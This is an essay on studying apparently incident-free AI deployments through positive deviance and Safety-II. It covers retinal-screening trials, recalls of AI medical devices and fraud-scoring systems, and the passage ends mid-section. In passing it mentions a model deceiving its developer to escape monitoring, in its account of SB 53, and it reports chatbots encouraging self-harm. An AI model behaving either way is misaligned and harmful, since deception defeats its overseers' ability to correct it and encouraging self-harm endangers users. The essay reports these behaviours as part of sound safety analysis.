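# What unusually incident-free AI deployments did differently

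## Positive deviance and what counts as an incident-free AI deployment

Positive deviance is an improvement method in which investigators look for people or organisations that consistently do better than others facing the same constraints, find out what they do differently, and help the rest copy it. *The Positive Deviance Approach* (Baxter and Lawton, 2022) describes how public health workers first used the term in the 1960s and how researchers brought the method into hospitals from the early 2000s.

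Some AI systems could be studied in the same way. Doctors, banks, passengers and consumers have used them for years or in very large numbers, with few serious failures on the public record. Their makers and operators may have done something others could copy, but they may also have been lucky, or the harm may have gone unrecorded. Telling these explanations apart requires careful use of the method, which is easiest to understand from the case that made it famous.

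### Well-fed children in poor families

In December 1990 Jerry and Monique Sternin arrived in Hanoi to open an office for the charity Save the Children. About two thirds of Vietnamese children under five were malnourished, and the gains from the usual feeding programmes had tapered off once the programmes ended. According to *Combating Malnutrition in the Land of a Thousand Rice Fields* (Singhal, Sternin and Durá, 2009), a government official gave Jerry Sternin six months to show results or lose his visa.

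The Sternins borrowed an idea from the nutritionist Marian Zeitlin, who had asked why some children in poor households thrived without any special resources. In four villages south of Hanoi, volunteers weighed some 2,000 children under three and found 64% of them malnourished. They then looked for well-nourished children in very poor families and found some. Villagers visited six such families in each village. The parents were collecting tiny shrimps and crabs from the rice paddies and adding them to the children's meals, along with sweet potato greens. Anyone could have gathered these foods, but most villagers thought them unsuitable for small children. These parents also fed their children three or four times a day instead of the customary two, and washed the children's hands before and after eating.

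In a later round, the village teams also visited a few better-off families whose children were severely malnourished. Together with the healthy children in poorer households, these "negative deviants" showed that money alone did not determine whether a child was well nourished.

The Sternins doubted that posters and lectures would change anyone's cooking, so mothers of malnourished children cooked together in a neighbour's house for 12 days. To take part, each mother had to bring a handful of the shellfish or greens. The children ate an extra meal there, and volunteers weighed them at the start and the end so that the mothers could see the difference. According to Singhal and colleagues, malnutrition fell by 85% in the pilot villages, and over the following years the programme became national and reached 2.2 million people.

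The fullest figures come from a round that ran from 1993 to 1995 in four communes of another district, which the Sternins and David Marsh reported in a chapter of Wollinka, Keeley and colleagues' *Hearth Nutrition Model* (1997). Severe malnutrition among children under three fell from 23% to 6%. Later accounts repeat this drop of roughly three quarters, sometimes without the word "severe". Over the same two years, the share of children of normal weight rose from 42% to 56%, so malnutrition of any degree fell from 58% to 44%, or by about a quarter. Both figures are correct, because the size of a success, like that of a failure, depends on the threshold used.

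It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from shrimps and greens. The four communes had no control group, and besides passing on recipes, staff dewormed the children, supplied eggs, tofu, fat and rice for the cooking sessions, and lent laying hens to families whose children still failed to gain weight. An independent survey by Vietnam's National Institute of Nutrition in October 1995 does support a real effect. It found 40% less malnutrition, and 68% less severe malnutrition, in an area with the programme than in a similar area nearby.

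Save the Children later ran a randomised trial in twelve communes because the early study designs had been too weak to establish cause, as Marsh, Schroeder and colleagues acknowledged in *The power of positive deviance* (2004). They wrote that children in the programme communes grew better. But the trial's abstract, in *An integrated child nutrition intervention improved growth of younger, more malnourished children* (2002), reports no statistically significant difference in growth across all 238 children. Only children who were already malnourished and 15 months old or younger lost less ground than their counterparts. Malnutrition was rarer at the outset than the researchers had expected, and some of the comparison children had also received deworming treatment. Either could have hidden a wider benefit. The practice was real and probably helped the children who most needed help, but its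 famous figures come from before-and-after comparisons.

Evaluators of a sister programme in Haiti raised a different doubt. In another chapter of Wollinka and colleagues' volume, they noted that the search for exceptional mothers kept turning up the same diet, which staff already knew. They came to think that the search worked mainly as persuasion, because a mother will believe a neighbour sooner than a nurse. A study of exceptional performers can therefore be worth doing even when it discovers nothing new, though the people running it should be honest about whether it produced a discovery or helped persuade others.

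### Four steps for organisations

*Research in action* (Bradley, Curry and colleagues, 2009) describes the version of the positive deviance method that best fits AI deployments, since companies and hospitals run AI systems, not families. Its example is the time a US hospital takes to reopen a blocked artery after a heart attack patient arrives. The national target was 90 minutes. In 2004 and 2005, fewer than half of patients were treated within that time, and performance had been flat for several years, yet a few hospitals were meeting the target.

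The first step is to find consistent top performers. The team used a national patient registry to pick about 35 hospitals whose median time was 90 minutes or less over their last 50 cases, favouring those that had improved most in the previous four years. Measuring over 50 cases makes it less likely that a hospital was chosen because of one good month.

The second step is to study them in depth. Researchers visited 11 of the hospitals, stopping when further visits yielded no new ideas, and interviewed 122 people, including cardiologists, nurses, technicians, ambulance staff and managers. This gave them a set of hypotheses.

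Researchers then test the hypotheses in a larger, more representative sample, which distinguishes the method from a collection of success stories. Eleven excellent hospitals might all hold a morning meeting, but the worst hospitals might too, and visiting only the best would not reveal this. The team surveyed 365 randomly selected hospitals and compared their practices with their times. Several practices were associated with shorter times, including using a single call to summon the whole treatment team (14 minutes shorter) and summoning it while the patient was still in the ambulance (15 minutes shorter). The survey did not test other candidates, such as support from senior managers, because the researchers limited it to things they could measure objectively with closed questions.

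The last step is to spread the practices that hold up. The team and the American College of Cardiology helped launch a campaign that about 1,000 of the 1,400 eligible hospitals joined, and by 2008 about 75% of patients were treated within the target time. The improvement can't all be credited to the campaign, because the government's Medicare agency was beginning to publish hospitals' results and attach modest payments to them in the same period.

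Bradley and colleagues say the method suits only fields that meet four conditions. The field needs a concrete, widely accepted performance measure that researchers can access; they give falls among elderly hospital patients as an area where no such public measure existed. Performance must vary, with some organisations consistently at the top. The top performers must be willing to explain what they do, and Bradley and colleagues expect little from the method where organisations guard their practices as trade secrets. There must also be enough comparable organisations to test the hypotheses on. AI deployments meet these conditions unevenly, and even in health care many positive deviance studies have stopped short of the third step.

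### Learning from accidents, and from their absence

Most safety work starts from failure. The model is aviation, where investigators establish what caused a crash and the whole industry changes its practice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, grew out of the same idea. Its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), set out to help developers anticipate what can go wrong when someone deploys a given system. But AI has no equivalent of aviation's investigators, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases depend mainly on what the trade press and news media have already published.

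Studying only failures also makes it hard to identify their causes. Suppose that nine out of ten failed systems had no human checking their output. If the same was true of nine out of ten successful systems, the lack of checking would not explain why some failed and others didn't. Failure records seldom include the figure for successful systems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), states that its counts depend on who publishes, and that safeguards that work are rarely reported.

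Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, developed a theory of safety based on studying success, which he calls Safety-II. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts it with Safety-I, the familiar approach, which defines safety as having as few adverse outcomes as possible and pursues it by removing or containing causes of failure. Safety-II defines safety as a condition in which "the number of successful outcomes is as high as possible", in Hollnagel's words as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. A Safety-II investigator watches ordinary work and asks how staff adjust to interruptions, shortages and odd cases so that things usually go right. The paper recommends combining the two approaches and keeping most existing accident methods.

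*Positive approaches to safety* (Plunkett and Plunkett, 2022) lists positive deviance among the strategies that complement Safety-II. The two are closely related, but positive deviance is narrower. Safety-II covers everyday success wherever it occurs, while positive deviance involves finding the performers who do better than their peers and working out what accounts for the difference.

Both approaches carry the risk that people start to treat a good run as evidence of safety. Sociologists use the similar-sounding phrase "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when an organisation departs from safe practice, suffers no accident, and gradually comes to regard the departure as normal. The standard example is NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) warns AI developers against doing the same, and recommends treating past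 successful deployments as precedent rather than proof. A clean record is a reason to examine a system closely, but the examination may or may not show that the system is safe.

### Incidents, exposure and rates

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones and finds that they differ on whether to count harm that nearly happened. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" events. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards". The European Union's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", mainly by harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers some events that precede any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially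 raises catastrophic risk.

Here, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused or contributed to harm. A *serious failure* is an incident involving death, injury, large financial loss, wrongful accusation or the loss of a legal right. A *near miss* is a fault that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught it in time or by chance. Suppose an AI tool fails to detect a bleed on a brain scan. This is a near miss if the radiologist spots the bleed anyway, an incident if the patient has to come back for a second scan and loses a day's work, and a serious failure if the delay leaves the patient with brain damage.

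These lines matter because a narrower definition makes for a cleaner record, as with the line between malnutrition and severe malnutrition in Vietnam. Repetition is another difficulty. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem whether a fault that recurs, or one that harms many people through the same model, counts once or many times. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database that matched 2025 conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. It estimated that those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few of them described a whole population of users rather than a single case.

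Even a well-defined incident count means little without *exposure*, the number of opportunities for harm. Depending on the system, exposure can be measured in miles, patients, transactions, users or conversations. Dividing incidents by exposure gives the *incident rate*. Suppose two hospital groups each use an AI tool to sort emergency patients by urgency. The first group has recorded 2 incidents among 10,000 patients, and the second has recorded 20 among 1 million. The second group has had ten times as many incidents, but its rate is 2 per 100,000 patients, compared with 20 per 100,000 for the first.

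It can change again. If staff in the first group record every incident while staff in the second record one in ten, the second group has really had 200 incidents, its rate is also 20 per 100,000, and the two tools are equally safe. Mengesha and colleagues make the general point that a raw count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × share of incidents that reach the record

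A low count of recorded incidents may mean that the system is safe, that few people use it, or that few of its incidents are recorded. The count is the product of usage, the incident rate per use, and the share of incidents recorded, so you need to know the other two to work out the incident rate from the count.

Good exposure figures are scarce. US rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes to the national road safety regulator, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the data lack the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. For some systems, researchers use rough substitutes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a fairly direct measure for driverless cars, California's records of autonomous miles, but an indirect one for deepfakes, the number of people who have bookmarked the relevant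 software on the code-sharing site GitHub. The risk per unit of exposure also varies. A mile on a dry, empty road offers less opportunity for harm than a mile through a city centre at night, so Lin and colleagues insist that a fair comparison also match the conditions in which the systems operate.

### Which deployments qualify

A deployment is an AI system in real use, together with the organisation that runs it and the purpose it serves. To be worth studying as a possible positive deviant, it should have seen long or heavy use, since a product launched last month has had little time to fail. It should also have real potential for harm, because studying a film recommendation program with a spotless history would not show how to avoid deaths. Finally, it should have few recorded serious failures relative to its exposure, which requires at least a rough estimate of the failure rate rather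 than just a count.

Four kinds of deployment contain good candidates. AI-enabled medical devices read scans, flag suspected strokes or screen for eye disease, and a mistake can blind or kill a patient. Payment fraud systems score card transactions and decide within moments which to block. Driverless cars carry passengers on public roads. Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on nearly everything for very many people, and some have fewer recorded harms than others.

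None of the four is free of incidents. The term "incident-free" describes their records, and only loosely. Medical devices that use AI have had malfunction reports and recalls, fraud systems block honest customers' payments, and driverless cars crash. The record for chatbots in general includes deaths. Both of the 2024 entries that Mengesha and colleagues matched to their question on self-harm were individual suicides. "Clean record" is a safer phrase, as long as it means few or no recorded serious failures, whatever the true number.

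An incident-free record has five possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same system. The developers may have found and removed the dangerous faults by testing thoroughly before release. The operators may have kept the system to a narrow task, with limits on what it could do and where, so that most of its errors were small or reversible. They may have monitored it closely in use and corrected faults before these did much damage. The record may reflect chance or survivorship bias, which comes from studying only the systems still in use and overlooking those withdrawn after a failure. Or harm may have occurred without anyone reporting it or connecting it to the AI.

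## The case for testing before release: medical devices

The simplest explanation of a clean record is that the developers found the dangerous faults before the product could hurt anyone. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. The makers of AI systems that screen the eyes of people with diabetes ran unusually rigorous trials, and regulators have almost no record of harm from these systems. Two studies of more than 900 AI medical devices also found fewer recalls among devices with published clinical testing, although that link is weaker than it first looks.

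### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision to this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx, a company in Iowa, built IDx-DR to screen for the disease in family practices. The system is autonomous, so no doctor reads the images before the patient gets a result.

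A clinic staff member photographs each eye twice. One algorithm checks the four pictures for focus, exposure, colour balance and field of view, and within seconds the operator knows whether to retake them. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and tries up to three more times. If the pictures are still too poor, the system gives no diagnosis. The company, since renamed Digital Diagnostics, now sells the system as LumineticsCore. Its *Indications for Use* tells clinics to send patients whose pictures are too poor to an eye care provider, because they may have serious disease.

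If the pictures are good enough, a second algorithm looks for the typical signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It has a separate detector for each sign and combines their outputs to report whether it detected more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to a specialist, and the rest come back for screening the following year.

### The trial behind the first authorisation

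In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had allowed in any field of medicine. The main evidence was a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx paid for the trial, so safeguards against bias in its favour were important. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient enrolled and denied IDx access to the system and its results until the data were final.

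The researchers also set the pass marks in advance, with advice from the FDA. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the system clears. To pass, the trial had to show, at a preset level of statistical confidence, that sensitivity was at least 75% and specificity at least 77.5%. The researchers aimed for a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 82.5%.

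The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the AI system after four hours of training. For comparison, certified photographers took three-dimensional pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the staff's pictures did, and scans that measured its thickness. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographers' images without seeing the AI's results.

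Of the 819 participants with usable results from both methods, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After preplanned statistical corrections, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The system produced a diagnosis for 96.1% of the participants whom the experts had been able to grade. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. Forty participants had no complete expert grade, but even if the AI had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had a sensitivity of between 33% and 73% against the same grading scale.

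An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten percentage points to a stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. If IDx had relied on the laboratory result, clinics would have expected the system to miss 3 in every 100 patients with the disease, rather than about 13. Testing under working conditions corrected that figure before the FDA made its decision.

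In the trial, IDx-DR did not flag six of the eleven participants who had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. The trial was not designed to measure this, and Digital Diagnostics states in its instructions that the system does not screen for glaucoma.

### Later tests, and use since 2018

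The FDA has since cleared competing systems, including Eyenuk's EyeArt in 2020 and, later, AEYE Health's AEYE-DS. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records the clearance of a system from a fourth company, iHealthScreen, in July 2026. Prospective trials, which enrol patients and then test the system on them, have remained common. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials of AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in all, though most of its authors work for AEYE Health.

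Digital Diagnostics ran a new study for a version of its AI system that uses a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study, which was registered in advance and took place at eight practices in 2023. The company did less testing for an earlier update, running it on data from the original trial, according to a copy of the FDA summary published by Innolitics (2022).

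*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest independent test. It ran eight commercial systems on images from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. The developers had not trained their systems on these images and could not see the human grades. Sensitivity ranged from 95.8% to 99.5% for proliferative retinopathy, and from 83.7% to 98.7% for all disease serious enough to refer to a hospital.

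The systems differed much more in how often they raised false alarms. Among people with no retinopathy, MONA.health's system flagged 4.3% and NEC's flagged 61.4%. The trade-off is that MONA.health's system caught 84.2% of the cases that needed referral, while NEC's caught 98.7%. A developer can make a system miss very few cases by having it flag most people. Rudnicka and colleagues propose using the systems as a first filter, with human graders checking every flagged case, so a false alarm would take some of a grader's time. When a clinic uses a system autonomously, each false alarm sends someone to a specialist unnecessarily.

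All eight systems had the European CE mark for medical devices or were awaiting it, yet two fell short of the 85% sensitivity that the English programme expects of its human graders. A health service that ran this test before buying could avoid those two. The results probably make the field look better than it is, because only 8 of the 25 invited companies took part. Digital Diagnostics was among those that did not, and Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some companies may have stayed out for fear of a poor result. A 2026 review in the trade magazine Retinal Physician describes an earlier comparison of seven unnamed systems on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

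The same system can score very differently depending on the reference standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a study of Dutch patients in routine care in which the IDx-DR system had a sensitivity of 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another.

Information about how widely these systems are used is patchy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, of more than 1,000 clinics. But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a 2025 review, cites a US analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues also note that Digital Diagnostics accepts liability by contract for diagnostic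 errors, which few AI companies do. This gives the company a strong reason to know its error rate.

Recorded harm from retinopathy detection devices is close to zero. The FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) database collects the regulator's records for each type of device. In May 2026, its page for these devices listed no recalls and one adverse event report, meaning a report that a device malfunctioned or was linked to injury or death. The report dates from 2025 and carries the codes for glaucoma and raised eye pressure. The page does not identify the product or describe the event, so it is unclear whether a system had missed a condition it was never meant to detect. The page appears to go back only to about 2021.

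Successful testing would produce an incident-free record, but so would light use, or vision loss that nobody traced to a missed result. Hanhart and colleagues point out that studies of these systems mostly measure diagnostic accuracy, not whether patients keep their sight.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

If testing before release prevents failures, AI devices with clinical evidence behind them should do better across medicine, not just in retinal screening. The US market allows a rough check, because most AI devices reach it through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a trial on patients, so some devices have clinical studies behind them and others have none. Researchers have compared how often devices in the two groups are *recalled*, meaning that the manufacturer corrects or removes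 a product already on the market.

In 2025, Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined 950 devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recall events. About 43% of these events came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The risk of a first recall also fell with time, from 3.4% of devices in the first year to 3.1% over the next two years combined and 1.7% over the two years after that. A fault that surfaces within a year was probably present at release, and better testing might have found it, although customers may also watch a new product more closely.

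Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's colleagues on the study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls", and suggested that the FDA could revoke clearances after five years if no supporting data had appeared. Dai has collaborated with Digital Diagnostics on several studies, without payment.

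The same data give less support to the idea that validation must include a prospective trial. Recalled devices without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial.

### How adjustment changes the result

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the more detailed analysis, covering 903 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The table shows the raw counts and the estimates from the paper's statistical model.

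| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled | Modelled one-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.69% (1.15–12.67%) |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 4.91% (1.63–16.81%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 5.40% (1.62–19.16%) |

In the raw counts, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one, but in the model their risk was only about a third higher.

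The model estimates time to recall. Its central quantity is the *hazard*, the rate at which recalls occur among devices that have not yet had one. Each characteristic of a device multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount, its *hazard ratio*, so a ratio of 2 means recalls come at twice the rate. The probability that a device has had a recall by time *t* is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/λ)^α × e^η]

Here λ sets the timescale, α determines whether the hazard rises or falls as a device ages, and η is the sum of the effects of the device's characteristics. The last column of the table applies this formula to a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and comes from a North American company, varying only the clinical evidence.

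The gap shrinks partly because the model adjusts for other differences between the devices, as it should. It also shrinks because the model assumes that most of its 30 or more characteristics have little effect, and pulls their estimates towards zero unless the data strongly support an effect. With only 43 recalls, this is a sensible guard against false findings, but it can also shrink a real effect. The published figures do not show how much of the change comes from each cause.

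The intervals in the table are wide and overlap heavily, but this does not prove the risks are equal, because all three share the same uncertainty about the typical device. The hazard ratio compares the risks more directly. For devices with missing information it was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a threefold one. Ren and colleagues counted a factor as raising the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, which is a fairly lenient standard. They list missing information among these factors, but not the known absence of a study. This is a problem for the argument for testing, because devices known to lack a study should show a raised risk at least as clearly as those with missing information.

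The type of device mattered much more. Manufacturers had recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%), but 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). The hazard ratio was 4.45, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. A scanner with built-in AI can have electrical faults, overheat or arrive badly packaged, and a clinical study of its algorithm would prevent none of these. If such machines also have clinical studies less often, part of the raw gap comes from the difference between machines and programs. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, so their odds ratio of 2.8 may be too high. The two studies are also not independent, because both start from the FDA's list of AI devices.

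Recall data also support testing devices with the people who will use them. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them. The hazard ratio was 3.33, though its interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71. A developer can't discover these problems by running an algorithm on stored images. A trial in which clinic staff use the device after four hours of training is much more likely to reveal them.

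### Harm, careful companies and rare failures

A lower recall rate is only indirect evidence of fewer serious failures, and neither study measured injuries. A recall may correct a label or remove a product before anyone is hurt, while a device with a dangerous fault that nobody has noticed is not recalled. Recalls are still a reasonable sign of faults that testing missed. Of the 182 events that Lee and colleagues counted, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, which can lead to the wrong treatment.

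Differences between device companies also complicate the comparison. A careful company may test more and also announce recalls sooner, which would make testing look less useful than it is. It may also write better software and train its customers better, which would exaggerate the benefit of testing. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Both studies also lack figures on how much the devices were used. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Wider use of their devices could also produce this pattern.

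Supporters of testing have a good reply to some of this, which is that recall studies cover only products that reached the market. The studies therefore leave out what may be the main benefit of a trial, keeping bad products from being sold. The two systems that missed the English standard show that such a test can separate weaker products from stronger ones even after developers consider them ready for sale.

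Rare failures are harder to detect in a trial. IDx-DR caught all 16 cases of proliferative retinopathy in its trial, but a system that missed one case in ten would have caught all 16 nearly a fifth of the time (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). The London data included 1,978 visits by people with proliferative disease, and every system missed some, from about 10 visits for the best to about 80 for the worst. The human graders who did the first reading of the images failed to refer 4.2% of the same cases, about as many as the worst system missed. Ruling out even rarer failures takes far more exposure than any trial provides.

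A trial can measure a system's common errors, which lets clinics plan for them. A clinic that knows its system misses about 13% of patients with more than mild disease can insist on yearly screening, which gives most of those patients another chance to be diagnosed before they lose sight. But the measured error rate holds only under the conditions of the trial. The IDx-DR trial tested adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it used one model of camera. The FDA's authorisation set similar limits. A trial of 900 people was enough to measure the system's accuracy largely because the system had to answer only one yes-or-no question.

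## The case for narrow scope and reversible errors: payment fraud systems

A narrow task like IDx-DR's is easier to test, and narrowness may also protect people more directly. If an operator lets a system take only small actions that people can easily undo, any errors left after testing will do little damage. Restrictions on a system's tasks, users, places or actions are *scope limits*.

Card-fraud detection is the strongest case for narrow scope and reversible errors. The models sometimes refuse honest customers, but the usual result is one failed payment. Other fraud systems that could freeze a bank account or trigger a demand to repay years of benefits have made similar mistakes and ruined people. The evidence is weaker on how much harm refused payments do in total, and sceptics can argue that card companies have an easier job.

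### How a bank decides on a card payment

When a customer pays by card, the payment request travels through a network such as Visa to the *issuer*, the bank that provided the card. Visa scores the request on the way, using a system called Visa Advanced Authorization. *Security at network scale*, by Visa's chief risk officer (Fabara, 2026), says the system checks payments for anomalies against more than 400 risk factors within milliseconds. *Risk Essentials*, Visa's product page for banks, adds that the system uses up to two years of an account's history, so a purchase can look suspicious because it is unusual for that customer.

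The score goes to the issuer, which makes the decision. According to Visa, the issuer can approve the payment, decline it or follow up with the account holder, for instance by texting to ask whether the purchase is genuine. Banks often add their own fraud models.

The last step may come weeks later, when a cardholder disputes an unfamiliar payment. If the bank confirms the fraud, the payment becomes a *label*, a known answer the model can learn from. Fabara writes that Visa continuously retrains its models on confirmed fraud. But these labels cover wrongly approved payments better than wrongly declined ones. A cardholder will probably complain about a fraudulent payment that the bank approved, but a customer whose honest payment was declined may just use another card, and the mistake then looks much like a fraud that the bank stopped. Asking customers to confirm a purchase fills part of this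 gap, because their answers are labels too.

The issuer also has to choose how much suspicion justifies a refusal. In a simplified version of the problem, let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss from approving a fraud, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest customer. Refusing is cheaper on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (L + C)

Suppose a fraud would cost $200, and refusing an honest customer costs $10 in lost fees and annoyance. The issuer should then refuse any payment with more than about a 5% (10/210) chance of being fraudulent, even though about 19 in 20 customers just above that threshold are honest.

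Suppose the bank responds to the same suspicion by freezing the whole account, and this costs an honest customer $5,000 in missed rent, late fees and lost work. The chance of fraud would have to exceed 96% (5,000/5,200) to justify the freeze. A model accurate enough to refuse payments may be far too inaccurate to freeze accounts. The calculation assumes that the bank treats the customer's losses as its own, and a bank that ignores them will freeze far too many accounts.

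### Decades of use

Card-fraud models have more exposure than almost any other AI system. Visa (2024), using figures from about 2022, claims more than 25 years of experience with AI and 160 billion transactions a year on 3.4 billion cards. It says its system can process 65,000 transactions a second. At that rate, the system would score as many payments in about three seconds as there were screening visits in the London test of retinal systems.

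With so many payments, even a low error rate produces many errors. If issuers wrongly refused one payment in a thousand, they would cause 160 million incidents a year across Visa's network. Most people can try again or pay another way, so very few of these incidents would be serious, but some would be, such as when a traveller with only one card needs medicine.

When a filter fails in the other direction and lets fraud through, the failure can also be large without doing lasting damage. In August 2025 German banks noticed millions of suspicious direct debits from PayPal and halted payments. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* cites a newspaper's estimate that the payments were worth more than €10 billion. The newspaper reported that PayPal's fraud filter had apparently failed, though PayPal spoke only of a temporary service interruption.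 According to it-daily's *Payment transactions affected throughout Europe*, the main effect was that merchants received legitimate payments late. The failure involved direct debits rather than cards, but it shows the value of a second institution that can stop a payment before the money has gone.

### Why the errors stay small

Errors do limited harm partly because the issuer judges one payment at a time, so a mistake about one purchase need not affect the next. The customer is also usually present or holding a phone, and can correct a false alarm within minutes by confirming the purchase.

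US law protects customers when the model misses a fraud. *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California in a lawsuit against Bank of America, summarises the rules for electronic payments from consumer accounts, including those by debit and prepaid card. A bank has ten business days to investigate a disputed payment, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. The bank must prove either that the customer authorised the payment or that the legal conditions for holding the customer liable are met. These rules provide no comparable compensation for a wrongly refused purchase, but that error usually costs much less.

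The issuer has reasons to avoid both errors. It may have to refund the customer if it approves a fraudulent payment, and it loses the fee and perhaps the customer if it declines a legitimate one, so it couldn't stay in business by declining everything. These incentives are imperfect, because a bank can sometimes pass the cost of fraud to a merchant and doesn't bear the customer's embarrassment when a payment is declined at the till.

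### Two government systems with wider powers

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. By August 2015 it had accused more than 40,000 people of fraud, with no human involved in the decisions, and demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman 2026) describes the case in detail.

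Some of the errors occurred because MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across all the weeks in a quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings afterwards. MiDAS would assume the person earned $500 every week and treat those reports as false. The software also worked from incomplete records because the agency had transferred data badly from its old system.

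When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched back six years, so many of the people it flagged had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. The agency didn't email, write or phone to tell them. If they didn't answer, MiDAS recorded fraud. Letters demanding money often went to the wrong address, and most people learned of the decision only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The agency then took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

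A later review of more than 22,000 of the accusations found that 93% did not involve fraud. According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused. Some lost their homes, and estimates of the number of bankruptcies range from more than 1,000 (Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*) to more than 11,000 elsewhere. The AI Incident Database lists all of this as one incident, number 373.

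The Dutch tax authority also adopted an automated system in 2013 to look for fraud in childcare benefits. According to Gilman, its algorithm associated low income and minority background with a higher risk of fraud, and people of foreign descent were about three and a half times as likely to be suspected. The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents and demanded repayments and fines that they could not afford. Over 1,600 children from affected families went into foster care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

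The table compares the two systems with card-fraud scoring.

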